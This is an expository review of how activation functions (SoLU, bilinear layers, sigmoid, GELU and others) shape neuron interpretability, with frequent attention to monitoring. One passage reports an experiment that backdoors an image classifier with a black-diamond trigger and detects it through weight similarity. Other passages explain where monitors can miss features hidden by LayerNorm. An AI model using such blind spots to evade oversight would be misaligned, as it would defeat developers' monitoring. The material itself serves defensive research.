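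The training loss can matter as much as the activation function. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained a small network on 100 features. When the loss squared each error, the network learned half the features perfectly and the rest not at all. With each of the five higher powers tested, from 2.5 to 8, which penalize large errors more, the network spread its errors almost evenly over all the features, as expected with superposition.

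### Why some directions become special

Most activation functions act on each neuron's value separately, so they treat some directions differently from others. For example, a layer with two neurons might apply Tanh to each entry of three vectors of length 2.

| Input | Angle from first neuron's axis | Output | Output length | Output angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0° | (0.96, 0) | 0.96 | 0° |
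| (1.85, 0.77) | 22.5° | (0.95, 0.64) | 1.15 | 34° |
| (1.41, 1.41) | 45° | (0.89, 0.89) | 1.26 | 45° |

An activation function applied to each neuron separately can change a vector's direction, but vectors along a neuron axis or exactly between the axes keep theirs. Elhage and colleagues call the neuron axes a privileged basis because the architecture singles them out. Training is then more likely to align features with those axes.

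Activations could line up with neurons for some reason other than the activation function. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this by designing activation functions whose special directions differ from the neuron axes. The networks were small autoencoders, which compress and rebuild images, in this case from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small photographs).

The method takes two of the function's special directions, rotates a narrow cone through the plane containing them, and measures the share of activation vectors inside the cone at each angle. If the activations cluster around the special directions, this share rises each time the cone passes one. Bird measured a layer with no activation function directly before it, so the clusters could not simply be the function's own output.

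After training, the activations clustered around the function's special directions, or directly opposite them, rather than around the neuron axes. They showed no such pattern before training. The number of clustered activations reached about 90% of the dataset in some planes but stayed close to zero in many others.

That experiment moved the special directions but did not remove them. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary Tanh with a version that treats every direction alike:

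f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x / ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the vector's length. All three vectors in the table would keep their direction and end up with length 0.96. The two functions give identical results along the neuron axes, and Bird kept the rest of the network free of special directions. The activations tended to collect in separate clusters with ordinary Tanh but stayed spread out continuously with the direction-free version. A similar comparison using variants of leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values without removing them, supported the same explanation.

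Clusters along known directions are convenient for monitoring, but they may partly reflect the activation function rather than the data. Bird also found preliminary signs that clustering was associated with slightly worse reconstruction.

### What a direction-free function does to neurons

A direction-free activation function changes only a vector's length, by an amount that doesn't depend on its direction, so rotating the vector before the function has the same effect as rotating it afterwards. Someone could therefore rotate the whole hidden layer and adjust the weights on either side to compensate, and the model would have the same outputs but different neurons. A label such as "neuron 12 detects boats" would depend on which rotation was used. A linear probe would still work if its weights were rotated too.

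*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) uses this freedom to simplify a network after training. It rotates the layers on both sides of a weight matrix so that each neuron in one connects to only one neuron in the next. Repeating this for alternate layers removes almost half the weights of a deep, wide network without changing its outputs, apart from rounding. Neurons with very weak connections then have little effect and can be removed. For interpretability, Bird suggests a different rotation that makes the activations as statistically independent as possible.

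Language models already contain something similar, because RMSNorm without its gains changes only a vector's length. Elhage and colleagues cite the residual stream as an example of a space with no privileged basis, which is one reason to read it with probes or sparse autoencoders rather than one coordinate at a time. In practice, the residual stream only approximately lacks a privileged basis, since RMSNorm's gains act on individual coordinates and massive activations occupy particular ones. Bird lists normalization and the optimizer, which updates the weights, among other possible sources of special directions.

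### When non-negative neurons separate factors

A special direction gives features somewhere to line up, but it doesn't guarantee one feature per neuron. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, prove that non-negative activity combined with low energy can guarantee it. Energy here means the average sum of the squared activations. Their basic theorem assumes that:

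- the data depend on independent factors, each with the same variance and a range from −a to a;
- each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant, and is never negative;
- the total variance of the neurons is fixed, so the network can't save energy by switching them all off.

Under these conditions, energy is lowest when each neuron depends on at most one factor. Mixing factors raises the energy because the neuron then needs a larger constant to avoid going below zero. Suppose two factors e₁ and e₂ range from −1 to 1. One neuron carries 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and another carries 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂. Each can fall to −1.4, so each needs a constant of 1.4, and the squares of the constants add up to 3.92. Two neurons that carry e₁ and e₂ separately have the same total variance, but each needs a constant of only 1, so the squares add up to 2.

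The factors don't have to be independent. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives an exact condition for networks that rebuild the factors with a linear readout and also keep their weights small. Roughly, the condition depends on whether the factors reach their extreme values together. In the example of a neuron carrying e₁ + e₂, the constant must be 2 if both factors are ever −1 at once, and its square is 4, more than the total of 2 for separate neurons. If the sum never falls below −1.2, a constant of 1.2 is enough. Its square is 1.44, so for uncorrelated factors mixing now gives the smaller total. In one experiment, removing a single data point changed the best arrangement from separate to mixed.

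Small ReLU networks with penalties on activity and weights followed the same pattern. Removing the data points where both factors are extreme made neurons mix the factors much more than adding correlations did. A neuron may therefore combine two properties that are never both extreme in the training data, even if they are only weakly related.

The original proof by Whittington and colleagues mistakenly left out a condition that matters for ReLU networks, which is that activity must be a weighted sum of the factors. The theorem needs this condition when the network has to predict data from its neurons. A later correction gives a counterexample with four neurons. Two carry the positive and negative parts of e₁ + e₂, and the other two do the same for e₁ − e₂, all suitably scaled. Every neuron mixes both factors, yet the energy is half that of the best arrangement the theorem allows. Four neurons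 that carried the positive and negative parts of e₁ and e₂ separately would use the same energy as the mixed set. So when neurons can split a signal into positive and negative parts, minimizing energy does not favor separating the factors in this case.

In shallow networks, neurons separated the factors underlying the data only when Whittington and colleagues imposed non-negativity and penalized both activity and weights. Penalties that encouraged sparse activity did not have this effect. When the data were a nonlinear function of the factors, only the later layers of a deeper ReLU network separated them.

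### How far this carries to language models

None of these experiments trained a language model, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings generalize to real networks. A function that acts on each neuron separately still makes the neuron axes special at any scale, because that follows from its formula. But how strongly features line up with those axes in a language model has to be measured.

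The separation theorem applies least well to language models. Neurons in a SwiGLU or GEGLU layer can have negative outputs, and standard training penalizes large weights but not large activations. Squared ReLU meets the theorem's non-negativity condition, but two squared ReLU neurons can still split a signal into its positive and negative parts, much as in the counterexample.

The opposed pairs in Elhage and colleagues' toy model resemble those in the sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, but the two may have different causes. The toy model formed pairs when features were rare, whereas the pairs in Gemma are common among frequently active features. The toy model also has no gates, attention or normalization, any of which could change which features share a dimension.

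## Softmax linear units and bilinear layers as designs meant to be read

Researchers have designed some feed-forward layers to be easier to interpret. The softmax linear unit (SoLU) changes the activation function so that more neurons each respond to a single recognizable concept. The bilinear layer has no activation function. It lets researchers work out what the whole layer computes from its weights, without running text through the model, but it does not aim to make single neurons meaningful.

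### How SoLU suppresses weak neurons

GELU is approximately x multiplied by the sigmoid of 1.7x, so each neuron's output depends only on its own pre-activation. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with softmax, which depends on the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

The softmax values are positive and add up to 1, so when one rises, the others fall. The table shows the effect on a layer with four neurons.

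| Pre-activations | After GELU | Softmax values | After SoLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (1.95, 1.95, 1.95, 1.95) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.84, 4.00, 0.84) | (0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |

The first two inputs both have length 4. SoLU preserves 95% of that length when it is all in one neuron, but only 25% when it is spread equally over four. A network that spreads a feature over many neurons therefore loses most of the signal, which pushes training toward putting the feature in one neuron and avoiding superposition.

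SoLU also complicates monitoring, because a neuron's output can change when its own input does not. If the second neuron in the first row also rose to 4, the first neuron's output would fall from 3.79 to 1.96. A monitor with a fixed threshold on the post-activation could therefore miss a feature because another strong feature was present. Reading the pre-activation avoids this problem.

### Anthropic's comparison of models with and without SoLU

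In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of models at Anthropic, ranging from 1 to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters at the largest size). The models in each pair had the same design and training settings except for the activation function.

With SoLU alone, a model performed like an ordinary one 30 to 50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. Adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU removed almost all of this drop. After that, the difference in loss was never equivalent to more than about a 5% change in model size, in either direction. Results on seven sets of benchmarks were similar overall, although SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions. Training slowed by less than 1%.

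To find out whether the neurons were easier to interpret, some of the authors rated 60 random neurons from each model at five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. A rater spent one or two minutes per neuron reading roughly 20 passages that strongly activated it. The rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

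| Model size | Interpretable without SoLU | Interpretable with SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

With only 60 neurons rated per model, the 9-point gap at 64 layers could easily be due to chance. The researchers could not explain why the benefit shrank. They suggest, as one possibility, that neurons in the largest model represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater can't recognize in two minutes.

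The extra LayerNorm also accounts for part of the gain. A 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

SoLU helped most in the early layers, where the same group had made almost no progress interpreting ordinary models. They found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and others that responded to a word split into several tokens, such as "Trend" followed by "ing". A neuron in a middle layer responded to numbers only when they counted people. Near the output, some neurons did the reverse of the early ones and helped to produce a word one token at a time.

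### Features hidden by the extra LayerNorm

LayerNorm rescales its input to a fixed length, so it can undo the suppression that SoLU is meant to provide. For example, SoLU turns (4, 4, 0, 0) into (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) into (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). LayerNorm then turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1), so the weaker pattern reaches the next matrix at the same strength as the stronger one. The softmax denominator has no effect on the model's final output, because it divides every neuron by the same number and LayerNorm cancels that division.

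Elhage and colleagues suspected that the LayerNorm after SoLU let models keep features spread over many neurons. These features would have values after SoLU small enough for an observer to ignore, but LayerNorm would enlarge them whenever no neuron was strongly active. To check, one author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially when describing body parts. Unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it, mainly among weak activations. The test was informal, and the author knew which examples were which. The explanation also fits the models' performance, which fell with SoLU alone, when spread-out features would be suppressed, and recovered with LayerNorm, which could restore them.

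A monitor on a SoLU model would therefore have to read the vector after the LayerNorm, because that is the vector the model uses. The values before the LayerNorm are easier to interpret but could give the false impression that nothing else is present.

### Stitching SoLU and GELU models together

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, tested whether SoLU also changes what the residual stream contains. They used SoLU and GELU models with three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and trained only a linear layer between them. The combined model's loss shows how much useful information the linear layer can pass on.

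Feeding a SoLU model's stream into a GELU model always gave a higher loss than the reverse. Brown and colleagues suggest that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers, so GELU models may represent more information that helps with prediction. But the asymmetry could also arise because the later layers of a SoLU model are easier to attach to. Joining a SoLU model to itself also worked better than joining a GELU model to itself. The researchers caution that their results may not hold in much larger models.

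### What became of SoLU

In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about their rating method. Further experiments made them doubt that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly reveal much about its weaker activations, especially in a design that encourages strong activations to be clear. They point to their group's later work with sparse autoencoders, which examined features over their whole range of activation and did not require a new activation function. None of the current open-weight models described earlier uses SoLU.

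### Reading a bilinear layer from its weights

A bilinear layer is a gated feed-forward layer without the activation function:

FFN(x) = W_down((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

Here x is the layer's input. Suppose someone wants to know what makes the layer write along a direction u, which could be the output direction for a word, a sparse autoencoder feature or the weights of a probe. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input, so the amount written along u is

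u · FFN(x) = Σᵢ (u · writeᵢ)(wᵢ · x)(vᵢ · x) = xᵀBx

where wᵢ and vᵢ are the neuron's two read rows and B = Σᵢ (u · writeᵢ) wᵢvᵢᵀ. The expression xᵀBx is called a quadratic form. It multiplies every pair of input entries, weights each product by an entry of B and adds the results.

Two more steps make B readable:

1. Replace B with S = (B + Bᵀ)/2. Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, only the sum of B₁₂ and B₂₁ matters, and averaging them leaves the output unchanged.
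2. Find the eigenvectors of S, which are the directions that S stretches or flips without turning. Because S is symmetric, they are perpendicular to one another, and the stretching factors λₖ (the eigenvalues) are real numbers.

If the eigenvectors eₖ have length 1, the output becomes

xᵀSx = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

Each term depends on only one direction. Directions with large positive eigenvalues raise the output, those with large negative ones lower it, and those with eigenvalues near zero have little effect on it.

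An activation function in the gate prevents this exact analysis. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, shows that any nonlinear gate function makes the two read rows affect the output differently. For example, a bilinear neuron with values 2 and 3 outputs 6 in either order, but a SwiGLU neuron outputs 5.28 when the gate value is 2 and the linear value is 3, and 5.72 when they are swapped.

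### An example with two inputs

Suppose a neuron's read rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its write column has a dot product of 1 with u. Its output along u is x₁x₂. The matrix B has a 1 in the top right entry and zeros elsewhere, and S has 0.5 in both off-diagonal entries and zeros on the diagonal. The eigenvectors of S are (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 0.5, and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue −0.5.

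| Input x | Contribution of (0.71, 0.71) | Contribution of (0.71, −0.71) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| (−2, −2) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If both entries are zero or positive, the neuron works like a logical "and", because either input alone activates both eigenvectors equally and their contributions cancel. The last row shows a limitation of squaring. It removes the sign, so a bilinear layer without biases gives x and −x the same output. The residual stream still keeps the difference between them.

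### What the eigenvectors revealed

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) first applied this method to small image classifiers with one bilinear layer, using the output for each class as u. Only a few eigenvalues per class were large, and many of their eigenvectors looked like recognizable parts of an image. For the digit 5, two of the strongest eigenvectors detected the top stroke in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom curve. The top eigenvectors of separately trained models of the same size had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

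The researchers also found faults by reading the weights. Models trained without added noise gave large weights to rarely active pixels at the edge of the image, which is a sign of overfitting. Using only these weights, without running the model, the researchers designed a pattern for the edge pixels that made the model misread digits.

Pearce and colleagues also used a puzzle from an interpretability contest, in which a network had learned a hidden rule for labelling digits. The network answered "true" if an image resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its negative. They trained a bilinear network on the same labels, and its strongest eigenvector showed the target image. They could not analyse the contest's original network this way because it was not bilinear.

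For language, the researchers trained a six-layer model with 33 million parameters on simple children's stories. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in the inputs and outputs of its feed-forward layers, then used the weights to see how the input features combined. In the fourth layer, they found an output feature that makes positive words such as "good" more likely after a negation. It activates when the input contains both a negation feature, for a word like "not", and a feature that predicts negative words. Two eigenvalues stood out, 0.62 and −0.66, and their eigenvectors worked much like those in the two-input example. Estimates of the feature's strength using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with its real value. The researchers say they picked this example because it was clear.

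They also checked output features more broadly in that model and in two models trained on web text, with 162 and 335 million parameters. When a feature was active, a single eigenvector predicted its strength with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features.

These results depended heavily on the sparse autoencoder. In one layer of the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. So the eigenvectors come from weights alone, but choosing a meaningful u in a deep model still requires data.

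An eigenvector can also mix several concepts. In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), the strongest positive eigenvector for the word "swim" in a one-layer model responded both to phrases like "love to" and to putting on clothes, probably because "swim" can begin "swimsuit". Eigenvectors must also be perpendicular to each other, which a model's real features often are not.

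### The performance cost

Pearce and colleagues compared the loss (lower is better) of three gated designs in a six-layer model of about 30 million parameters. ReGLU is a gated layer with ReLU in the gate.

| Training budget | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

The SwiGLU model needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss, but the bilinear layer ran faster, so the two models had almost the same loss after equal training time. Faster software for SwiGLU could restore its advantage.

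In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained models of about 500 million parameters on web text until they reached a loss of 3.0. Replacing SwiGLU with a bilinear layer made almost no difference. Replacing softmax in the attention layers too, so that nearly the whole model used only sums and products, required about 4% more training data. This version also had about 10% more parameters. In smaller models, the bilinear versions did much worse, which Riggs attributes to training settings tuned for the standard design at that size.

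*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes a new function for the gate and reports that the function matches SwiGLU's performance and data efficiency while preserving the useful structure of bilinear weights.

### Converting TinyLlama by fine-tuning

A developer may not have to train a bilinear model from scratch. Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama-1.1B, a SwiGLU model trained on 3 trillion tokens, by gradually straightening its activation function. They used a family of functions with an adjustable constant β:

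Swish_β(x) = x · sigmoid(βx)

At β = 1, this is SiLU. At β = 0, the sigmoid is always 0.5 and the function is the straight line x/2. At x = −2, the output is −0.24 for β = 1, −0.54 for β = 0.5 and −1 for β = 0.

They lowered β steadily from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million, all on one GPU. These 400 million tokens equal about 0.013% of the original training data. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned on the same text with β left at 1, and the gap was still shrinking when training ended. In an earlier attempt with about 105 million tokens, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found that setting β to 0 at once gave the same final loss as lowering it gradually.

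The conversion results show that the converted model can still predict text, but not that its eigenvectors are easy to interpret. They also don't show whether the model represents the same concepts in the same directions as before, so existing probes and steering vectors would need retesting. A monitor that works on the converted model would not necessarily be accurate for the original.

### Interactions across several layers

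In a single bilinear layer, only pairs of input entries interact. A second layer multiplies those products together, so up to four entries can interact. With L layers, up to 2ᴸ entries can interact, or 256 for eight layers. Repeating the eigenvector analysis layer by layer quickly becomes impractical. In a model of width 300, each output can have 300 eigenvectors in the last layer, 90,000 in the layer before it and 27 million in the one before that. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg concluded that this method probably won't scale to large models without improvements.

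In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) developed a method that analyses all of a network's layers together without writing out every interaction. It finds the hidden directions that matter most to the final output and removes the rest. They tested it on photographs of house numbers, using networks with up to four bilinear layers. These networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth. In a three-layer network, they could remove about 70% of the hidden dimensions without losing accuracy.

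Most of the computation in that network's first two layers was nearly linear, so the researchers could trace features back to the image. Analysing each layer separately had not revealed this. Dooms and colleagues warn that deeper models may have complex interactions across layers that are harder to understand.

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses similar mathematics to compare two versions of a model without test data. Its measure, tensor similarity, equals 1 only if one model's output is always a positive multiple of the other's. The researchers trained a house-number classifier, then added a backdoor by training it further to label any image containing a small black diamond as 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was still 81%. The table shows how sharply each measure separated the versions before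 and after the backdoor.

| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last measure works best but requires knowing the trigger in advance. Tensor similarity detected the change without that knowledge and showed which output the change affected. It does not identify the trigger, and it needs an earlier version of the model for comparison. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also applied tensor similarity to a language model with only two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and 2.9 million parameters.

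Work on larger language models remains limited. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey of the wider family of methods, ranks interpretability as their second least developed use, ahead of only tokenization.

### Normalization and attention

Most transformers also contain normalization and attention softmax, which are not simple sums and products. Normalization does little to complicate the analysis of a single feed-forward layer. If a token's residual stream h has root mean square r, the output along u is hᵀSh/r², with RMSNorm's gains folded into S. Dividing by r² scales every eigenvector's contribution by the same factor, so it doesn't change the contributions' signs or relative importance on that token.

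In a model with several layers, r depends on the outputs of earlier layers, so the model is no longer a simple polynomial. Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by changing the normalization. Dooms and colleagues divided by an average that they could fold into the weights after training. The language model in the tensor similarity experiments normalized only once, just before the output, using a single scale taken from the first token. Riggs, however, kept RMSNorm and also normalized the attention queries and keys, so part of that model falls outside the exact analysis. Another option would be to remove normalization from a trained model, as researchers did with LayerNorm in GPT-2.

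### From readable weights to a monitor or steering vector

When the direction u is the weights of a trained probe, the eigenvectors show which inputs make a layer raise or lower the probe's score. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, tried this on an agent that moves through a maze to find cheese. They replaced its ReLU layers with bilinear ones, and it performed about as well in four games. A probe trained on 2,000 mazes with cheese at a certain position and 2,000 without cheese detected cheese there with about 99% accuracy in several layers.

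They then traced the probe's main direction back to the weights of an earlier layer. The strongest positive component responded most strongly at the cheese but also responded to other patterns. The strongest negative component subtracted the responses to those other patterns, leaving the response to the cheese. These two components explain how the layer produces the signal, which the probe's accuracy alone does not. But the probe's main direction accounted for only 30% of the variation in its weights, and it took 16 directions to reach 90%.

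The eigenvalues also limit how far a layer can move a probe's score. Apart from the gains, RMSNorm fixes the squared length of the layer's input at d, so the layer's contribution must lie between d times the smallest eigenvalue and d times the largest, even on untested inputs. In the two-input example, it lies between −1 and 1. Pearce and colleagues suggest that bounds on a layer's output could eventually support safety guarantees. However, such a bound covers only one layer, and in a large model it might be too wide to be useful.

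For steering, the algebra gives an exact prediction where SwiGLU allows only an approximation. Adding αv to a bilinear layer's input changes its output along u by

2α xᵀSv + α² vᵀSv

The second term depends only on the weights and the steering vector, so an operator can calculate it in advance. The first also depends on the token. At high strengths, the second term dominates unless it is zero, and the effect can reverse if the two terms have opposite signs. Scaling the layer's whole input preserves the direction of its output, but adding a larger steering vector changes the input's direction, so it does not simply activate the same pathways more strongly. A reader suggested that it would in the comments on Riggs's post, then withdrew the claim.

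*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies the same mathematics without changing the model. It trains a separate bilinear autoencoder on the model's activations to find curved sets of related activations as well as straight directions. The paper suggests that this could make steering more reliable but leaves that for future work.

None of these experiments tested a safety monitor on a bilinear language model. Weights can show which combinations of inputs would raise a deception probe's score, but not how often those combinations occur in honest text. A developer would still need labelled examples to set the alarm threshold and measure false alarms.

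## One small transformer trained with different activation functions

Public models with different activation functions usually also differ in size, data and training method. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin came closer to a controlled test by training the same small language model with each of five kinds of neuron. Sigmoid and softplus made it much easier to tell from a neuron's weights which tokens drive it, with little or no loss in performance. They also made it harder to give a neuron a new association.

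### The five models

All five models are the size of GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream, but they have no biases. Each was trained for one pass through OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens, with the same learning-rate schedule. Four have plain feed-forward layers of 3,072 neurons, with GELU, sigmoid, softplus or ReLU as the activation function.

The fifth model uses set operators. Each neuron has two read rows, whose dot products with the input pass through sigmoids to give A and B. The neuron adds A × B times one write column and A × (1 − B) times another. A × B works like "A and B", and A × (1 − B) works like "A and not B". If A is 0.9 and B is 0.8, the products are 0.72 and 0.18. Each layer has half the usual number of neurons, which keeps the parameter count the same. The model needed an extra training objective because earlier versions built entirely from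 these neurons had failed to train.

Oskin trained eight copies of every model except the ReLU one, which had fewer. He excluded three GELU and three sigmoid runs with clearly worse perplexity, partly because failed runs can score as more readable. The table gives the range over the remaining runs. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Activation function | Monotone | Injective | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
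|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | No | No | 19.0–19.7 | 24.8–27.4% |
| Sigmoid | Yes | Yes | 19.3–19.4 | 24.3–27.4% |
| Softplus | Yes | Yes | 19.3–19.8 | 22.4–26.9% |
| Set operators | In A | n/a | 19.2–19.4 | 23.4–27.4% |
| ReLU | Yes | No | About 10% higher | 20.8–21.9% |

GELU's typical LAMBADA score was about a point above those of sigmoid and softplus. With so few runs, the difference could be noise or a small real disadvantage for those two functions. ReLU was clearly worse, which Oskin attributes to the information it discards. ReLU's disadvantage was smaller in *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026), where a GPT-2 model of the same size, trained on Wikipedia text, had a perplexity of 77.64 with ReLU and 73.76 with GELU, a gap of about 5%.

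The four new models also differ from the GELU model in their attention layers, which use a sigmoid to limit the values that attention collects from each token to between 0 and 1. Oskin didn't train a GELU model with this change, so some differences between the GELU model and the others may come from attention. Comparisons among the sigmoid, softplus and ReLU models don't have this problem because all three have the same attention layers.

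### Predicting a neuron's drivers from its weights

A neuron's drivers are the tokens that raise its output most. Oskin measured how well its read row predicts them:

1. Take the 512 most frequent tokens in the training text. Insert each one at a fixed position in 16 passages and average the resulting inputs to the feed-forward layer. This gives one average vector per token in each layer.
2. Subtract the mean over all the tokens from each average vector, and take the dot product with the neuron's read row. The K tokens with the highest results are the predicted drivers.
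3. Insert the same tokens in 16 other passages and average the neuron's post-activation for each. The K highest are the actual drivers.
4. Count the overlap between the two lists and correct it for chance.

If the lists share a fraction s of their tokens, the corrected agreement is

(s − K/512) / (1 − K/512)

With K = 8, two random lists would share 1.6% of their tokens on average, so lists that share five of eight tokens have an agreement of 62%. With K = 256, random lists would share half of their tokens on average, so lists that share 75% have an agreement of only 50%.

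The overlap depends heavily on using the average vectors from step 1. When Oskin compared the GELU model's read rows with the output directions for tokens instead, the overlap was only 7%, because a middle layer represents tokens differently from the output.

| Activation function | Agreement, 8 tokens | Agreement, 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 58.9% | −9.5% |
| Sigmoid | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Softplus | 80.0% | 82.4% |
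| Set operators (A only) | 78.8% | 82.8% |

At 256 tokens, the GELU lists shared about 116 tokens on average, fewer than the 128 expected by chance. The sigmoid lists shared about 233.

The actual drivers also vary with the passages used to find them, which limits how closely predictions can match them. When Oskin measured the sigmoid model's drivers on two separate sets of passages, the two lists agreed by 79.2% at 8 tokens and 81.6% at 256. The predictions from the sigmoid model's weights were therefore about as accurate as this test can detect. For GELU, the limits were 72.4% and 69.6%. Its neurons have reproducible drivers even far down the list, but the predictions from the weights rank them in the wrong order.

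Sigmoid and softplus scored almost the same, even though sigmoid's output stays between 0 and 1 and softplus's has no upper limit. This kind of readability therefore doesn't require a bounded output. The more complicated set-operator neurons did no better than sigmoid or softplus.

### Why GELU reverses the order

In three runs of the GELU model, 60 to 62% of all pre-activations were below −0.75, where GELU's output falls as its input rises. The table shows what happens to four tokens whose pre-activations are correctly predicted from the weights.

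| Token | Pre-activation | GELU output | Sigmoid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1.95 | 0.88 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Third | −1 | −0.159 | 0.27 |
| Fourth | −3 | −0.004 | 0.05 |

Sigmoid keeps the order, while GELU swaps the last two tokens. A short list of drivers contains mostly tokens with positive pre-activations, and GELU also keeps the order of these. Longer lists include more tokens from the range where GELU reverses the order, so agreement falls as K grows.

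Oskin tested this explanation on the trained GELU model without changing the model. He ranked tokens by their average pre-activation and compared that ranking with one based on average output, computing the output with different activation functions. With GELU, agreement was about 67% at 8 tokens and 55% at 32. With softplus or sigmoid applied to the same pre-activations, agreement was 96 to 99%. The weights, tokens and passages were identical, so only the function could have caused the difference.

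The GELU model's attention layers provide another check because no activation function acts on the values they collect. In a similar test on these layers with 256 candidate tokens, agreement was 84% for lists of 8 tokens and 90% for lists of 128. For neurons, agreement fell from 60% to −12%.

A monotone function is guaranteed to preserve the order of tokens' pre-activations within a single passage, but averaging across passages can change that order. Suppose one token gives a pre-activation of 0 in two passages, and another gives −3 in one and 2 in the other. The first token has the higher average pre-activation (0 against −0.5), but after softplus the averages are 0.69 and 1.09, so the second token ranks higher. The high scores for softplus show that such reversals were uncommon in these models.

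The reversed range can still be useful to the model. Kong and colleagues found that it lets neurons in Pythia 1.4B distinguish words that ReLU would treat alike. But the reversed range misleads people who assume that a higher pre-activation always means a higher output. Researchers can avoid this mistake in an existing GELU model, without retraining it, by ranking examples by pre-activation.

### ReLU's score depends on how drivers are ranked

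There are two reasonable ways to rank the tokens that actually drive a neuron. Averaging the neuron's output for each token finds the tokens that drive it most strongly overall, while ranking the tokens within each passage and averaging the ranks finds those that drive it most consistently. ReLU's scores are very different under the two rankings. In the table, the first two result columns use 256 candidate tokens and correct for chance, and the last gives uncorrected overlap.

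| Activation function | By average output, 8 tokens | By average output, 128 tokens | By average rank, 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 60% | −12% | 34–38% |
| Sigmoid | 74% | 68% | 67–71% |
| ReLU | 51% | 14% | 76–80% |

ReLU is the most readable of the three activation functions by average rank, but the least readable by average output at 8 tokens. Its decline on longer lists is unsurprising, because they soon include tokens with mostly negative pre-activations, for which the neuron's outputs are nearly the same.

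Average rank favours sigmoid and softplus by construction, because both are strictly increasing and so the actual ranking within a passage always matches the ranking by pre-activation. Oskin therefore used average output for the main comparison. Sigmoid's agreement at 8 tokens is about a third higher than GELU's by average output, but about twice as high by average rank.

### Knowing the tokens without knowing the concept

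A correct list of drivers may still have no obvious meaning. One sigmoid neuron responded most to words such as "city", "place", "home", "country" and "school", but its list also included "enough" and "asked". Oskin measured how much of a neuron's response to its top 40 tokens came from tokens with similar embeddings (the vectors a model first assigns to tokens). The share was 28% in both the GELU and sigmoid models, and 39% with softplus or set operators.

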